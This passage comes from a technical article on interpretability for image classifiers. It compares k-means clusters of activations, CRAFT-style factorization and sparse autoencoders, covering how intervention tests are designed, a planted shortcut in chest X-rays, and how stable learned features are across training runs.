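| Cluster | Positions | Mean evidence per position | Drop in bird score | Average drop for a random region of equal size |
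|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 30 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Body | 15 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Head | 5 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Removing the background lowers the score as much as removing the body, and twice as much as removing the head. But compared with random regions, the head matters twice as much as expected for its size, and the background matters less than expected.

In earlier layers the shape of the region also matters, because the following convolutions combine neighbouring positions. Replacing scattered positions creates more artificial borders than replacing one compact patch. The random regions should therefore have realistic shapes, such as the cluster's own outline moved elsewhere or a cluster outline from another photograph. Zeros or copied means may also be unlike anything the network normally computes, which would cause some of the drop. The random regions help control for this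 because they receive the same kind of replacement values.

Matching the cluster's size may not be enough if its vectors are unusually long. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* dealt with a similar imbalance when comparing the effects of removing two groups of features, one of which was active less often and less strongly. It removed four features from the weaker group for every one from the stronger group, so that both removals took away roughly the same total activation.

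The bird clusters pose a practical difficulty because NAVE joins the vectors of three blocks, but the network never computes with the joined vector. An experimenter therefore has to intervene in one block at a time. Block 2 is the natural choice because it has the finest grid and a change there passes on to blocks 3 and 4. Each cell in block 4's 3 × 3 grid covers as much of the photograph as 16 cells in block 2, so replacing one would remove far more than an eye.

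A drop in the score shows that the region matters, but not that the network treats everything in the cluster as one concept. For cluster 8, one could replace the heads and the watermarks separately. If replacing the heads affected the bird score and replacing the watermarks didn't, that would suggest the later layers distinguish between them even though the clustering does not. A small drop is also hard to interpret, since another part of the image may provide the same evidence.

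### What disagreement can mean

The easiest explanation to test is a poor choice of K. If the disagreement vanishes when the analyst cuts either tree a little higher or lower, it reveals little about the network. If it persists, the analyst can next check how many images it affects. If it affects only one photograph in the class, that photograph may show only part of the object or have a wrong label, like the outliers in the LoCE experiments. If many photographs show the same disagreement, the class may contain a subgroup.

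*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision networks, describes a way to find such subgroups, which also appears in the 2023 paper by Fel, Boutin and others. The method factorizes the activations of a class's images to obtain class-level concepts, then estimates how much each concept contributes to the class score for each image. A two-dimensional map, called a strategic cluster graph, places images with similar contributions close together and colours each point by the image's most important concept. The groups on the map are images that the network classifies for similar reasons, even if they don't look alike.

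Two numbers describe each concept. If M images belong to the class and concept k is the most important one in Mₖ of them, then

prevalence = Mₖ / M,

reliability = share of those Mₖ images that the network classifies correctly.

For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel had a prevalence of 90%, meaning that it dominated nine tenths of the samples. A concept described as a pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. It can dominate at most the remaining tenth, so correcting all its errors would raise accuracy for lemons by at most six percentage points. The concepts also help to explain mistakes on other classes. The network classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

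Prevalence is stricter than reuse because it counts a cluster only in photographs where that cluster contributes the most. An eye cluster could occur in 95% of bird photographs and still have a prevalence of zero if something else always contributed more. The same analysis would work for clusters of position vectors, using the drop in score from the intervention to measure each cluster's contribution. An analyst could then check whether the photographs with poor agreement lie together on the map. If they do, the network probably classifies them for different reasons than the rest of the class, and a single clustering of the class may not suit both groups.

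Disagreement can also come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but is unrelated to the object. Boubekki and colleagues deliberately created one in a copy of one hospital's chest X-ray data by adding a small black box at a random position to every image without pneumonia. They trained ResNet50 networks to predict pneumonia using either the original or the altered data, with and without augmentation (random changes to the training images), and then clustered the activations of 200 images with K = 10.

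In the networks trained without boxes, adding a box changed the clusters in only one of the two X-rays shown. In both networks trained with boxes, the clusters changed strongly, with one or two surrounding the box and others changing across the rest of the image. In the network trained with boxes but without augmentation, the clusters no longer separated the lungs and picked out only the box and part of the abdomen. Boubekki and colleagues conclude that this network had strongly overfitted to the boxes.

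This comparison shows more about the effect of training than a comparison with an untrained network would, because the two sets of training images differ only in the boxes. The boxes in the training data therefore probably caused the stronger reaction, though two X-rays are a small sample. A black box also stands out, which may be why the result for one X-ray changed even in networks that had never seen a box. One could test whether a network relies on the box by adding it to X-rays that show pneumonia and checking whether the prediction changes.

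Comparing image and class clusterings might or might not reveal this shortcut. Clustering an X-ray without a box still produces five clusters, which could follow weak contrasts between lungs and background. If the pooled clusters mostly separate boxes from their surroundings, that whole X-ray may fall into one of them, and the two clusterings would disagree. In an X-ray with a box, both clusterings would probably single out the box. Reuse would also be perfect among the images without pneumonia, since all of them have a box. High agreement and reuse are therefore compatible with a network that has learned little besides the shortcut.

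Reliability has the same limitation. If the test images contain the same boxes, the network would correctly classify nearly all of those whose main concept is the box. Reliability would fall only on images in which the box and the diagnosis no longer occur together.

### Several concepts at one position

Clustering gives each position exactly one label, but a position may show several things at once, such as a feather that is also striped. Fel, Boutin and colleagues criticize k-means for this reason, saying it cannot capture combinations of concepts.

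Overlapping concepts can also make the two clusterings disagree. In an invented example with two channels, feathers activate the first and stripes activate the second. The table gives the number of positions of each kind in one photograph and in the whole pool.

| What is there | Vector | Photograph | Pool | Image clustering, K = 2 | Class clustering, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feather | (1, 0) | 40 | 1,000 | 1 | X |
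| Striped feather | (1, 1) | 20 | 2,000 | 2 | X |
| Striped branch | (0, 1) | 10 | 4,000 | 2 | Y |

The striped feather is equally far from the plain feather and the branch, so size weighting makes k-means group it with whichever is rarer. In the photograph, the branch is rarer, so the clusters separate plain from striped. In the pool, the plain feather is rarer, so the clusters separate feathers from branches. The adjusted Rand index for this photograph is only 0.17, although both divisions are reasonable and the vectors are identical.

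With K = 3 the disagreement would disappear, but only because each combination would then have its own cluster. Ten attributes can produce 1,024 combinations. A method that allows several concepts per position could describe all of them with ten directions.

Factorization, as in CRAFT, is one such method. It also allows a more precise intervention. To evaluate importance scores, Fel, Boutin and colleagues set the coefficient of one concept to zero and leave the others unchanged. This could remove "striped" from a feather while keeping "feather", whereas replacing the whole position vector removes both.

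### Sparse autoencoders and their stability

Sparse autoencoders are the most widely discussed alternative to clusters. For an activation vector x they compute

z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c,

where σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is its strength. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖², often with a penalty that keeps z sparse. The TopK variant instead keeps only the k largest entries. A striped feather can therefore activate one feature for feathers and another for stripes.

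This flexibility doesn't guarantee that the features are the network's own units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders twice, once by their columns in D and once by their rows in W, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%.

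Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds for the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

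Vision networks show the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found an average similarity of about 0.5 between runs of a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2. Older methods of concept extraction were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. They report that features became much more stable when they restricted each feature's direction to a weighted average of real activation vectors. In practice, they used k-means centres of the activations.

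In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute that gain to the starting point. The runs started with the same k-means centres as their features, so they did not differ before training. The table gives the average cosine distance between two runs on DINOv2 vectors from rabbit photographs, with the mean subtracted.

| Autoencoder | Distance between runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 |
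| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0.243 |
| Ordinary, shared k-means start | 0.068 |

An ordinary autoencoder with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one. When runs on a language model began from different starting points, the archetypal runs also converged more slowly. Brzozowski and Chung tested only a few settings, so the restriction may help elsewhere. But their argument also applies to clusterings, because two k-means runs from the same centres, or a class clustering started from one image's clusters, would agree partly because of the shared start.

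Good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder's features are stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million activation vectors from a language model. With 5 million vectors, reconstruction was already close to that of the full version, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Because the random seed matters so much, even two full-size runs might have well under 100% of their features in common.

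Researchers disagree about what the instability means. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that low consistency between runs suggests that the autoencoder has not found a well-defined set of features. In their experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, consistency rose and fell with how well the autoencoders recovered those features. They also found TopK autoencoders more consistent than standard ones in the settings they chose, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite.

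*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a less pessimistic account, based on 96 autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also lay in a similar region of activation space from run to run, so they seem to be different axes for the same region.

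In three dimensions, for example, one run might find the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might find (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space. Clustering is similarly ambiguous when activations vary continuously, because the borders between clusters are then arbitrary.

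### The case for clusters

Clusters take much less computation than autoencoders. Clustering the 800 birds on a 12 × 12 grid means grouping 115,200 vectors, whereas Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained their vision autoencoders on up to 250 million vectors per pass, for 50 passes. Clusters are also easier to inspect. Ten clusters cover every position in the class exactly once, so one person can look through the patches and name all ten clusters in an afternoon. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, researchers have to rely on a language model for most of the descriptions.

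K-means was also the most stable of three methods that Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared on ten ImageNet classes and three networks. They extracted concepts from different subsets of a class's images, matched them across subsets, and measured the cosine distance between matched concepts. The distances were 0.04 to 0.08 for k-means, 0.14 to 0.17 for non-negative factorization and 0.38 to 0.43 for PCA. But k-means had the largest reconstruction error in all three networks.

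Some of this advantage may come from how similarity is measured, because cluster centres share the pool's average activation. In Brzozowski and Chung's DINOv2 data, the mean similarity between k-means centres was 0.30 before they subtracted that average and about zero afterwards. PCA directions are at right angles by definition, so their similarity isn't inflated in this way. Having few concepts also raises consistency, as it does for sparse autoencoders. Finding a few stable clusters and many unstable features therefore doesn't show that clustering is more faithful.

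Boubekki and colleagues acknowledge that k-means may be too simple for networks with complex representations, but consider the simplicity worth the loss. Their comparison with PCA supports this view when the task is finding objects. They replaced the five clusters with five principal components, which can overlap at a position, and tested six networks on two sets of photographs. Each method scored higher in six of the twelve cases. Finding an object mainly requires separating it from its surroundings, so the result doesn't show how much is lost by giving each position a single label when the task is to tell a plain feather from a striped one.
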